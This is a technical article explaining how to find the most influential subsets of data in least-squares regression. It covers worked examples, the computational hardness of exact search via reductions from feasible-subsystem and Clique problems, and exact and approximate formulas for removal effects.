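# Finding the most influential subset of training data: exact search, greedy approximation and worst-case influence

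## What the question is and the terms needed to state it

When we fit a statistical model, we can ask how much a result depends on a few data points. The most influential subset of a dataset is the small group of points that changes a chosen result the most when we remove it and refit the model to the rest. Economists search for such groups to learn whether a published effect depends on a few households or countries, and machine-learning researchers do so to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

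The groups can be very small. Rugged terrain generally goes with weaker economic development, but not in Africa, and *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) examines whether two small island nations account for the African exception. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a microcredit trial of about 16,500 households in which deleting one household flips the sign of the estimated effect on profits. They argue that this sensitivity matters even if the deleted data are correct, because surveys miss some people, others refuse to answer, and the population that a policy reaches always differs somewhat from the one studied. If losing one row in a thousand would reverse a finding, such small differences might reverse it too.

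### A regression with five points

The problem is easiest to see in linear regression. Least squares fits a line by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared vertical gaps between the data and the line. For the five points below, the fitted line is 2.6 + *x*, with slope 1.

| *x* | Observed outcome | Fitted outcome | Residual | Leverage | Slope after removing this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
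| 1 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.6 | −1.6 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.6 | −6.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 15 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 0.92 | −2.60 |

The residual is the observed outcome minus the fitted one. A point's leverage is the amount its fitted value rises when its own outcome rises by one unit, which is 0.92 at *x* = 10 but only 0.20 at *x* = 4. Leverage depends on the explanatory variables alone and lies between 0 and 1. Its average is *d*/*n*, the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, which is 2/5 here because the line has an intercept and a slope. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) treats leverage above twice that average as high. Cross-leverage is the change in one point's fitted value when another point's outcome rises by one unit, which is −0.16 for the points at *x* = 1 and *x* = 10.

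The point at *x* = 10 has a residual of only 2.4 because its high leverage pulls the fitted line close to it. A line fitted to the other four points slopes downward and misses the fifth by 30 units. Some of the most influential points have small residuals, which Welsch and Kuh gave as a reason not to rely on residuals.

The target is the single number the analyst is interested in, such as a coefficient or a prediction. The removal effect of a set *S* is the target on the full data minus the target after refitting without *S*. If the target is the slope, the point at *x* = 10 has a removal effect of 1 − (−2.6) = 3.6. The point at *x* = 1 has an effect of −0.43, because removing it raises the slope.

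Removal effects are not additive. Removing the points at *x* = 1 and *x* = 10 together leaves a slope of −3, a removal effect of 4, although their separate effects sum to about 3.2. Removing the point at *x* = 1 raises the slope if no other point is removed, but lowers it if the point at *x* = 10 is already gone. Removing these two points lowers the slope more than removing any other pair, yet a ranking of points by how much each one's removal lowers the slope would put the point at *x* = 1 last.

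### Three versions of the problem

In the fixed-budget version, the analyst chooses a number *k* and looks for the set of at most *k* points with the largest removal effect, called the most influential set. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this "at most *k*" definition, whereas *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) requires exactly *k* points. The two definitions give different results when every further deletion would undo part of the change. The largest attainable effect can then shrink as *k* grows if the analyst must delete exactly *k* points, but it never shrinks if the analyst may delete fewer.

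To find the stability, the analyst instead names a change, such as a flipped sign, and looks for the smallest number of points whose removal produces it. The positive slope in the table has a stability of 1. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call the smallest set of points that produces the change the minimal perturbing set, and Broderick and colleagues report its size as a share of the sample.

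A method for either of these versions also solves the other. Under the "at most *k*" definition, the stability is the smallest *k* at which the largest removal effect reaches the required change. An analyst who can solve the fixed-budget problem can therefore find the stability by raising *k* one at a time or by binary search, which takes about 14 runs for 10,000 points.

*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) allows points to be partially removed. Each point gets a weight between 0 and 1, least squares minimises the weighted sum of squared residuals, and the amount removed is *n* minus the sum of the weights. Fractional stability is the smallest amount that must be removed to bring the coefficient to zero. For the five points it is about 0.83, since the fitted line becomes flat when the point at *x* = 10 has a weight of 0.17 and the other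 four keep full weight.

Deleting whole points is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, so fractional stability never exceeds whole-point stability. Moitra and Rohatgi note that some optimal fractional solution has at most *d* + 1 weights strictly between 0 and 1, so the two tend to involve much the same points. An analyst can delete the points with those weights, along with the points whose weight is already 0, and refit. If the sign flips, the whole-point stability lies between the fractional value, rounded up, and the number of points deleted. In the example, both bounds are 1. If the sign does not flip, the fractional value is still a lower bound, but the analyst has not yet found a set of whole points whose deletion flips the sign.

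Sign conventions and names differ between papers. Hu et al. and Broderick et al. subtract in the opposite order, taking the refitted value minus the full-data value. Broderick et al. call the largest change the Maximum Influence Perturbation, and others abbreviate the search problem as MIS or MISS.

### Why resampling does not answer the question

The bootstrap and the jackknife are standard statistical tools for measuring how an estimate varies across many possible samples. The bootstrap redraws the dataset many times with replacement, and the jackknife leaves out one point, or some fixed number of points, at a time. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) contrasts the bootstrap, which tests the removal of random subsets, with the stricter requirement that an estimate be robust to the removal of any *k* points.

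Deleting one of the five points at random leaves the slope between 0.96 and 1.43 four times out of five, and the remaining deletion is the worst case. Kuschnig and colleagues explain that removing the most influential set of size *k* gives the extreme end of the distribution that the jackknife would produce if it went through every deletion of *k* points.

Random draws from a large dataset almost never reach that end. Suppose a result depends on fifteen particular rows out of many thousands. A bootstrap sample omits any given row about 37 per cent of the time, but it omits all fifteen only about three times in ten million, so the bootstrap would probably not reveal the dependence.

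Standard errors don't measure the worst case either, as Broderick and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose σ is the noise in the estimate, which in a simple regression is roughly the spread of the residuals divided by the spread of the explanatory variable. The standard error is σ/√*n*, which shrinks as data accumulate. Dropping the share α of points whose removal changes the estimate most moves it, to a first-order approximation, by σ times a factor that depends on the shape of the data. As *n* grows, that factor approaches a constant above zero, and it never exceeds √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1 per cent, the change is therefore at most about 0.1σ, which is ten standard errors when *n* is 10,000 and a hundred when *n* is a million. Real data usually fall well short of this bound, but because the standard error keeps shrinking towards zero and the worst-case change does not, dropping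 1 per cent of the rows can reverse a conclusion even when the standard error is tiny. This can happen even when the model is correct and the data contain no errors.

### Influential sets and outliers

A set of training points is influential relative to a target, so an influential set is not just a set of outliers. Penn State's course text *Influential Points* defines outliers and high leverage without reference to a target. An outlier is an observation whose response is very different from the model's prediction, and a high-leverage observation has an unusual combination of explanatory values.

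A point's influence depends on the target. The clear outlier in the table is the point at *x* = 4, with a residual of −6.6. Its removal effect on the slope is zero, because it sits at the average value of *x*. If the target is instead the predicted outcome at *x* = 4, deleting the point raises that prediction from 6.6 to 8.25, more than any other single deletion does.

Moitra and Rohatgi add that some outliers work against a conclusion, so deleting them strengthens it. Cleaning the data first does not replace the search either. When Broderick and colleagues re-analyzed a Mexican cash-transfer trial, they found that trimming outliers in the outcome did not necessarily reduce sensitivity.

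### From single points to sets

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed the best-known measure of influence for single points. Cook's distance compares all the coefficients with and without one point and scales the difference by the uncertainty of the estimates, so it depends on both residual and leverage. Cook tried it on employment data from 1947 to 1962. The largest standardised residual was for 1956, but deleting that year changed the coefficients little. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, and an analyst looking only for the largest residual or only for the highest leverage would have missed it. Cook also gave a version for chosen combinations of coefficients, an early form of the target.

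Many more single-point measures followed. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of them and argued that three, with some graphs, were enough.

As early as 1977, Welsch and Kuh wrote that it is easy to construct examples in which a group of high-leverage points goes undetected by any check made one row at a time. They considered repeatedly deleting the worst point and recomputing, but judged that this does not fully cope with the problem. In 1980 they and David Belsley published *Regression Diagnostics*, the standard book on the subject. Kuschnig and colleagues take from it the definition that observations are influential if omitting them, individually or together, has a large effect compared with omitting most others. Moitra and Rohatgi cite the same book for the computational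 obstacle to finding jointly influential subsets.

Progress on influential sets was slow after that. In 2015, Roberts, Zheng and Martin were still working on masking, in which a point shows its influence only after one or more others are removed (*An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*). Konrad and Kuschnig attribute the delay to the amount of computation required, and note that researchers often preferred robust estimators, which limit the effect of extreme points without identifying the worst set.

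Broderick, Giordano and Meager revived the question in a paper they first circulated in 2020. They fixed a target, such as the sign or significance of one effect, and gave a fast approximation that works for a wide range of estimators. They used it to show that removing less than 1 per cent of the sample overturns results in several economics papers. They advised researchers to read such results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discard them.

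### What to fix before computing

The analyst should first choose a target quantity that matches the claim being tested. For a positive, statistically significant coefficient *b* with standard error *s*, the sign flips if deleting data pushes *b* below zero. The coefficient loses significance at the usual 5 per cent level if the lower end of the confidence interval, *b* − 1.96*s*, falls below zero. It becomes significant with the opposite sign if the upper end, *b* + 1.96*s*, falls below zero. The standard error changes with each deletion, so the analyst has to recompute it along with the coefficient.

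The set whose deletion lowers a target most is rarely the set whose deletion raises it most. In the five-point example, if only one point is deleted, removing the point at *x* = 10 lowers the slope most and removing the point at *x* = 1 raises it most. Reversing the sign of the target turns one search into the other, and an analyst who wants the largest change in either direction has to run both.

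The choice of budget *k* needs a justification. One sensible basis is the share of the data that could plausibly have gone missing or come out differently, for instance through non-response. Broderick and colleagues often use 1 per cent or less, and some of the results they examined still hold after 5 or even 10 per cent of the data is removed. Computing the stability avoids choosing *k*, but someone still has to decide whether the result is small.

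The last choice is the unit of removal. If a survey interviewed each household five times, the analyst could delete single interviews or whole households, and a result can be stable when one interview is removed but fragile when one household is. Removing whole groups makes sense where errors or omissions would affect a whole group at once, as when one field team collected all the data from a village. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) makes a similar choice for records that someone adds to a dataset, setting separate limits for each contributor and each site. For removals, the analyst can let *k* count groups instead of rows, but should then report how many rows those groups contain, since one large site may hold a tenth of the sample.

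## Why exact search is hard

### Counting the candidate sets

The obvious way to find the most influential set is to delete every possible set of *k* points, refit each time and keep the largest change. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten points out of a hundred. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking them all at a microsecond each would take roughly 200 days, and that checking every set of eleven would take about four and a half years. Enumeration is infeasible for a dataset the size of the microcredit trial. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deleting 16 points out of 16,500, about 0.1 per cent. At one second per analysis, the search would take over 10^46 years.

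These figures rule out enumeration, but they don't prove the problem is hard, because an algorithm may not need to check most of the sets. Picking the ten largest of a hundred numbers also involves 17 trillion candidate sets, yet sorting the list gives the answer immediately. If the effect of removing a set were the sum of the effects of removing each point alone, the most influential set would be just as easy to find. Even when the effects don't add up, a fast exact method sometimes exists, as Konrad and Kuschnig show for regressions with one coefficient.

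Computer scientists usually argue that a problem is hard by reduction. They take a problem already believed to be hard and show how to rewrite every instance of it as an instance of the new problem. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one too.

### Turning equations into a regression

Moitra and Rohatgi start from the Maximum Feasible Subsystem problem. We are given *n* linear equations in *d* unknowns. The equations usually cannot all hold at once, and we want to find the largest number that can. We write equation *i* as v_i·λ = c_i, where v_i is a list of *d* known numbers, λ is the list of unknowns, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

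Each equation becomes one data point. Its outcome is c_i, and its explanatory values are c_i followed by the entries of v_i. The regression has no intercept and *d* + 1 coefficients, and the target is the coefficient on c_i. Since the outcome equals the first explanatory value, setting the target coefficient to 1 and the others to 0 fits every point exactly.

If some coefficients fit all the points with zero error, they also fit any subset with zero error, so least squares must reach zero error whichever points we delete. Suppose that the first coefficient is 0 after a deletion. The c_i term then drops out, and the other coefficients, λ, must satisfy v_i·λ = c_i for every point we kept, so λ satisfies all the kept equations at once.

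Conversely, if some λ satisfies a group of equations, the coefficients (0, λ) fit the corresponding points perfectly once we delete all the others. The stability of the regression is therefore *n* minus the largest number of equations that a single λ can satisfy. Allowing partial removal doesn't change this, because least squares must still fit every point with positive weight exactly, however small the weight.

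Take four equations in one unknown, with v = 1, 2, 1, 3 and c = 2, 4, 3, 6:

| Equation | First explanatory value (c) | Second explanatory value (v) | Outcome (c) | Holds at λ = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2λ = 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| λ = 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3λ = 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The only least-squares fit to all four points has coefficients (1, 0). Setting λ = 2 satisfies the first, second and fourth equations, so the coefficients (0, 2) fit the three points that remain after we delete the third, and the stability is 1. Keeping the third point would force λ = 3, which satisfies no other equation, so we would have to delete three points instead of one.

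With one unknown, this is easy for any number of equations. Each equation gives a value for λ, and we count how many of the others it satisfies. With *d* unknowns, it can take *d* equations to determine λ, so the same method has to try every group of *d*. With 1,000 equations, that means 1,000 trials for one unknown and about eight trillion for five. The problem gets harder as the number of coefficients grows, but the number of points to delete doesn't affect the number of trials.

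### An exact algorithm for a few coefficients

Moitra and Rohatgi also give an algorithm that decides exactly whether the fractional stability is at most *k*. It runs in n^{O(d³)} time, where *d* is the number of coefficients. For fixed *d*, this is polynomial in *n*, whereas trying every subset takes about 2^n refits.

Suppose the first coefficient is fixed at zero, and let λ be the other *d* − 1 coefficients. Each choice of λ gives every point a residual. The coefficients are a weighted least-squares fit if, for each of the *d* explanatory variables, the weighted sum of residual times variable is zero. We need to find λ and weights between 0 and 1 that meet these *d* conditions, with the weights adding up to at least *n* − *k*. Written this way, the problem has *n* + *d* − 1 unknowns, and general methods for such problems take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

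The algorithm therefore eliminates the *n* weights. For a fixed λ, the weighted sums that the allowed weights produce form a convex set in *d* dimensions. This set contains the zero vector unless some plane separates the two. Suitable weights therefore exist if, for every direction *u*, some allowed weights make the weighted sum non-negative along *u*. Checking one direction is simple because we only need to multiply each point's residual by the component of its explanatory values along *u* and see whether the *n* − *k* largest products have a non-negative sum.

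Only the order of those products matters. A list of *n* numbers can have *n*! orders, but these products can have only n^{O(d)}, because they are quadratic functions of just 2*d* − 1 unknowns, the entries of λ and *u*. The algorithm lists all of these possible orders, then uses a method that James Renegar published in 1992 to decide whether some λ passes the test for every *u*.

This algorithm is impractical on real data. With three coefficients, *d*³ is already 27, before any constant in the exponent, and Moitra and Rohatgi use approximate methods in their experiments. The algorithm matters because it shows that a regression with few coefficients does not require a search that is exponential in the number of data points.

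### The lower bound and the fall of its premise

In 2022 Moitra and Rohatgi showed that no method can keep *d* out of the exponent if a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. Earlier work had shown that, under ETH, Maximum Feasible Subsystem has no n^{o(d)} algorithm, where o(d) means any exponent that grows more slowly than *d*, such as √*d*. The reduction extends this bound to stability.

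ETH concerns 3-SAT. Given *m* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them, we must decide whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes about 2^m steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^{cm} steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

The conjecture is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently released algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^{o(m)} steps. *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input. The result has been formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new exponent as roughly *m* log log *m* / √(log *m*). The ratio of this exponent to *m* shrinks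 to zero, but extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

This does not make any stability calculation faster. But the n^{o(d)} lower bound, as Moitra and Rohatgi stated it, depends on an assumption now known to be false, so it proves nothing by itself. The same applies where papers from before October 2026 cite the bound.

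The reduction from equations to regression does not use ETH, so another assumption can replace it. Brunner and colleagues recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out exponents such as m^{0.99}, and many old lower bounds still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. But it cannot separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, so it does not restore a bound as sharp as "no n^{o(d)} algorithm".

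Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses two alternatives based on Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph with *N* vertices contains *q* vertices that are all joined to one another. The standard assumption in the field, FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm solves Clique in time F(q)·N^c for any computable function *F* and constant *c*. Szeider's stronger *k* × *k* Clique Hypothesis concerns graphs laid out on a square grid and implies that Clique has no F(q)·N^{o(q)} algorithm. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to refute either assumption.

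Both give a lower bound for stability, because a Clique question translates directly into linear equations:

1. Number the vertices from 1 to *N*, and create one unknown for each of the *q* places in the clique.
2. For each place and each vertex, add the equation "unknown = vertex number". Repeat these equations so often that the best solution has to give every unknown a vertex number.
3. For each pair of places and each edge between vertices *a* and *b*, in both orders, add the equation x + (N + 1)y = a + (N + 1)b, where x and y are the unknowns for the two places. Among vertex numbers, it holds only when x = *a* and y = *b*.

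Each pair of places can satisfy at most one equation from the third step, and only if the two chosen vertices are joined. All the pairs can satisfy an equation at once exactly when the graph has a clique of size *q*. The system has *q* unknowns, and the number of equations is polynomial in *N*. Under the *k* × *k* Clique Hypothesis, exact stability therefore has no n^{o(d)} algorithm, as before. Assuming only FPT ≠ W[1], it has no algorithm whose running time is a function of *d* times a fixed power of *n*. Since Clique is NP-complete, exact stability is also NP-hard when the number of coefficients can grow with the data.

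So the practical conclusion from the 2022 result still holds, but for different reasons. A large gap remains between the exponent in the lower bound, which is about *d*, and the exponent in the algorithm, which is *d*³.

### Robust regression and its relatives

A second group of hardness results concerns a related problem, robust regression. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) defines it as ignoring up to *k* rows and choosing coefficients to minimise the error on the remaining rows. Several earlier papers called this problem NP-hard, but Price and colleagues point out that the proof those papers cited seems to concern a different problem, regression with few non-zero coefficients.

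Robust regression and the search for an influential set have different objectives. Robust regression minimizes the error on the rows it keeps, so it tends to remove rows with large errors, whether or not they affect the conclusion. The search for an influential set chooses rows only by their effect on the target coefficient after refitting, even if the remaining rows fit badly.

In the five-point regression from the previous section, both searches can choose the point at *x* = 10, since deleting it also cuts the sum of squared residuals from 73.2 to 1.2. Otherwise, they favor different deletions. The second-best deletion for robust regression is the point at *x* = 4, which has no effect on the slope. Deleting the point at *x* = 1, the best choice for raising the slope, leaves a sum of squares of about 42.

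Price and colleagues show that robust regression is NP-hard even to approximate. It is NP-hard to get within any given factor of the lowest error achievable by ignoring *k* rows, even if we may ignore 2*k* rows or any other constant multiple of *k*.

The proof uses equations of the form x + y − z = b. Work by O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which almost all such equations can hold at once from one in which only a small share can. In the first kind of system, ignoring a few equations brings the error to zero. In the second, some error remains even after we ignore many more. An algorithm that guarantees an error within some multiple of the smallest possible error would have to reach zero whenever zero is possible, so it could tell the two kinds apart.

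These equations also fit Moitra and Rohatgi's construction. If 99 per cent of the equations can hold at the same time, deleting 1 per cent of the points is enough to bring the first coefficient to zero. If fewer than 10 per cent can, we have to delete more than 90 per cent of the points. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so with no limit on the number of coefficients, no polynomial-time algorithm can give even a crude estimate of stability in the worst case, unless P = NP.

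Price and colleagues add a more precise bound, that robust regression takes about n^{k/2} steps, assuming the conjecture that finding the lightest clique of *k* vertices in a weighted graph takes about N^k steps. This conjecture has also been disproved. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in N^{3−δ} steps for some fixed δ > 0. A fast shortest-path algorithm also gives a fast search for the lightest triangle. When *k* is a multiple of three, we can treat each clique of *k*/3 vertices as a single vertex of a larger graph, and the lightest triangle there is the lightest *k*-clique in the original. The search then takes fewer than N^k steps by a fixed power of *N*. The NP-hardness results do not depend on this conjecture.

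Statisticians have studied problems closely related to robust regression since the 1980s. Least median of squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the median squared residual. Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the *q* smallest squared residuals, which is the same as ignoring the *n* − *q* rows that fit worst. Both problems are NP-hard, as Bertsimas and Mazumder note in *Least Quantile Regression via Modern Optimization* (2014), citing Thorsten Bernholt.

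Bertsimas and Mazumder still solved real cases of least quantile regression, which replaces the median with any chosen rank. Earlier exact methods had handled about 50 points and five coefficients. Bertsimas and Mazumder wrote the problem for a general-purpose integer optimization solver and started it from good approximate solutions. They solved problems with 100 to 500 points and proved the answers optimal in under two hours. With 10,000 points, their method found better solutions than any publicly available alternative but could not prove them optimal in that time. Even on a dataset of 44 points, the solver found the best solution quickly and took longer to prove it was optimal.

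### What the hardness results leave open

The regressions in Moitra and Rohatgi's reduction are very unlike real ones. They fit the data perfectly, and the deletions that overturn the conclusion make them singular, so the remaining data no longer determine a unique set of coefficients. In the four-point example, once the third point is deleted, the first explanatory variable is exactly twice the second. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 2) then fit equally well, as do infinitely many others. The formal definition of stability counts the conclusion as overturned if any of these fits has a first coefficient of zero.

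The same thing happens in every regression built this way, because the original coefficients still fit the data perfectly after any deletion. Statistical software would report a collinearity problem or drop a variable, rather than report that an effect had disappeared. If an analyst counts only deletions that leave a unique fit, the first coefficient in these regressions always stays at exactly 1, and the reduction no longer proves hardness. The reduction therefore does not establish that exact search is hard for noisy data whose explanatory variables remain well separated after the deletions.

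The hardness results also leave a gap for approximation when there are few coefficients. Moitra and Rohatgi point out that their reduction cannot show that estimating stability to within a small share ε of the sample requires n^{Ω(d)} time, because the problem they start from is too easy to approximate. One can draw roughly d/ε equations at random, solve every group of up to d of them, and check each solution against the full list. With high probability, the best solution found satisfies at most εn fewer equations than the optimum. The number of groups is about (d/ε)^d, which does not depend on n.

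An audit often needs only an approximate answer. Moitra and Rohatgi argue that it hardly matters whether overturning a conclusion takes deleting 1 or 2 per cent of the data, since the conclusion is fragile either way. None of the results above rules out a fast method with a guarantee when there are only two or three coefficients and this kind of error is acceptable.

A successful search is convincing even though exact search is hard. If a heuristic finds twelve points whose deletion flips the sign of an estimate, one refit confirms it, whether or not deleting eleven would have been enough. A failed search is only weak evidence that the result is stable, because the heuristic may have missed an influential subset. For many NP-hard selection problems, a greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve a fixed fraction of the best possible value, but that guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which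 the effects of removing points need not have.

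## Formulas for the effect of removing points without refitting

Any practical search has to score many points or sets, and refitting the model each time is slow. With least squares, refitting is unnecessary because the coefficients after any deletion can be calculated exactly from quantities already computed for the full data. For other models, similar formulas give approximations.

### Removing one point

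Let X be the table of explanatory values, with one row per point and a column of ones for the intercept, and let y be the list of outcomes. We write x_i for the explanatory values of point *i* as a column, and a prime for swapping rows and columns. The least-squares coefficients θ solve the normal equations, X'Xθ = X'y. Deleting point *i* subtracts x_i x_i' from the matrix X'X and x_i y_i from the right-hand side, so the new coefficients θ_{−i} satisfy

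(X'X − x_i x_i') θ_{−i} = X'y − x_i y_i.

If we put the old coefficients into the left-hand side instead, the result is too large by x_i r_i, where r_i is the point's residual. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(X'X − x_i x_i') (θ − θ_{−i}) = x_i r_i.

To solve this we need the inverse of the matrix on the left. It differs from X'X by a single product, x_i x_i', which mathematicians call a rank-one change, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

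(X'X − x_i x_i')^{-1} = (X'X)^{-1} + (X'X)^{-1} x_i x_i' (X'X)^{-1} / (1 − h_i).

Here h_i = x_i' (X'X)^{-1} x_i is the leverage. When we multiply by x_i r_i, the right-hand side becomes (X'X)^{-1} x_i r_i times 1 + h_i/(1 − h_i), which equals 1/(1 − h_i). The effect of the deletion on the coefficients is therefore

θ − θ_{−i} = (X'X)^{-1} x_i r_i / (1 − h_i).

If the target is one coefficient, we need only one entry of this list. Let a_i be the matching entry of (X'X)^{-1} x_i, which is how much the coefficient rises when the outcome of point *i* rises by one unit. The removal effect is a_i times r_i/(1 − h_i), and the second factor is the gap between the point's outcome and the prediction of a model fitted without it. Deleting a point therefore changes the coefficients exactly as much as replacing its outcome with that prediction.

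In the five-point example, a_i for the slope is the distance of *x* from its mean of 4, divided by the sum of squared distances, 50. For the point at *x* = 10, this is 6/50 = 0.12. The point has a residual of 2.4 and a leverage of 0.92, so the line fitted to the other four points misses it by 2.4/0.08 = 30. Removing the point therefore lowers the slope by 0.12 × 30 = 3.6, from 1 to −2.6, which matches the result of refitting.

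The influence score is a_i r_i, without the division by 1 − h_i. It is 0.288 for this point, less than a twelfth of the true effect. If we remove only a share *t* of the point's weight, the same derivation gives an effect of t·a_i r_i/(1 − t·h_i). Removing half the weight lowers the slope by only 0.27, and most of the fall comes as the last of the weight is removed. The influence score is the value at *t* = 1 of the tangent to this curve at *t* = 0. For a point with a leverage of 0.01, it would be off by 1 per cent.

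### Removing a set

The same subtraction works for any set *S*. Let X_S hold the removed rows, X_{−S} the kept rows and r_S the residuals of the removed points in the full-data fit. Konrad and Kuschnig derive

θ − θ_{−S} = (X_{−S}' X_{−S})^{-1} X_S' r_S.

The formula also covers ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, if we add the penalty λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. As written, though, it needs a new inverse for every set. Hu and colleagues use the Woodbury identity, the version of Sherman–Morrison for several rows at once, to express the effect through the inverse we already have:

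θ − θ_{−S} = (X'X)^{-1} X_S' (I − M_S)^{-1} r_S, where M_S = X_S (X'X)^{-1} X_S'.

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. M_S is a *k* × *k* matrix with the leverages of the removed points on its diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. (I − M_S)^{-1} r_S gives, for each removed point, its outcome minus the refitted model's prediction.

For the points at *x* = 1 and *x* = 10, M_S has 0.38 and 0.92 on the diagonal and −0.16 off the diagonal. The residuals are 4.4 and 2.4, and multiplying them by (I − M_S)^{-1} gives −1.33 and 32.67. Multiplying these by the a_i values, −0.06 and 0.12, and adding the results gives 0.08 + 3.92 = 4, the exact removal effect of the pair. The residual at *x* = 1 has changed sign, which is why deleting only that point raises the slope, but deleting it after the other point lowers the slope.

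For two points *i* and *j* we can write the inverse out. The effect is a fraction with the denominator

(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j) − h_ij²

and the numerator

(1 − h_j) a_i r_i + (1 − h_i) a_j r_j + h_ij (a_i r_j + a_j r_i).

The cross-leverage h_ij appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the denominator it is squared, so it always makes the fraction larger. In the numerator it can make the fraction larger or smaller, depending on the signs of the residuals and of h_ij. If h_ij is zero, the effect of removing the pair is the sum of the effects of removing each point alone.

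Checking one candidate set this way takes roughly kd² + k²d + k³ multiplications, while a refit takes about nd². With 16 removed points (k), 16,500 rows (n) and ten coefficients (d), that is about 8,000 multiplications instead of 1.65 million.

### Cutting the series short

The trouble with the set formula is that we cannot score points separately and add up the scores, because (I − M_S)^{-1} depends on the whole set. Most fast methods replace it with something simpler. It equals the infinite series

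(I − M_S)^{-1} = I + M_S + M_S² + M_S³ + …,

which converges whenever the kept rows still determine the coefficients. Hu and colleagues show that each term corresponds to one order of the Taylor expansion in the weight of the removed points.

Keeping only *I* gives the sum of the influence scores. Adding M_S gives the second-order group influence, which *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed for models with any smooth loss. Another approach keeps only the diagonal of M_S, setting all cross-leverages to zero. The inverse then has 1/(1 − h_i) on its diagonal, and the result is the sum of the exact single-point effects (the leverage-adjusted scores).

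The table shows the result of each formula for the pair above and for ten identical points, each with a leverage of 0.09 and an influence score of 1.

| Formula | Replaces (I − M_S)^{-1} with | Ignores | Pair at *x* = 1 and *x* = 10 | Ten identical points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | I | Leverage and cross-leverage | 0.02 | 10 |
| Second-order group influence | I + M_S | M_S² and all later terms | 0.13 | 19 |
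| Leverage-adjusted scores | 1/(1 − h_i) on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | Cross-leverage | 3.17 | 11 |
| Exact formula | – | Nothing | 4 | 100 |

Neither correction is always better. Leverage adjustment works well for a single extreme point but barely corrects for a cluster, because no point in the cluster has much leverage alone. Hu and colleagues give the exact effect of removing *c* copies as *c* times the influence score, divided by 1 − c·h_i. Here that denominator is 0.1, so the exact effect is ten times the sum of the copies' influence scores. The second-order formula captures some of this increase but still greatly underestimates the effect.

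The sum of the influence scores can also have the wrong sign. If we delete the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 10, the line through the remaining two has slope −4, so the true effect is 5, but the three influence scores add up to −0.03.

How fast the series converges depends on the largest eigenvalue of M_S, which is the largest factor by which M_S can stretch a list of residuals. For the pair, this eigenvalue is 0.96, and it takes 127 terms to get within 1 per cent of the right answer. The eigenvalue never exceeds the sum of the leverages in the set. In a regression with ten coefficients and 16,500 points, the leverages of sixteen average points sum to about 0.01, and the influence scores are usually good enough for such a set. But the sets sought in an audit are not average, because high leverage is one of the things that makes a set influential.

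The formula of Basu and colleagues differs slightly from I + M_S. As they reduce the weight of the removed group, they raise the weight of all other points to keep the total constant. This doesn't change the final refit, but it multiplies the two terms of the expansion by (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² and 1/(1 − p)², where *p* is the share of the data removed. When *p* is 1 per cent, these factors are 0.9999 and 1.02, so we can ignore them for small sets.

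In their tests with logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, the second-order term helped most with large groups. For random groups of more than 36 per cent of the data, it almost always improved the correlation with the true effects by over 40 per cent. The gain was marginal for small random groups, but at least 15 per cent for groups drawn from a single class, where the points resemble each other and cross-leverage matters more.

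### Regression with one coefficient

With a single explanatory variable and no intercept, X'X is just the sum of the squared *x* values, and the matrix inverse becomes ordinary division. The set formula reduces to

removal effect of *S* = (sum of x_i r_i over the removed points) / (sum of x_i² over the kept points).

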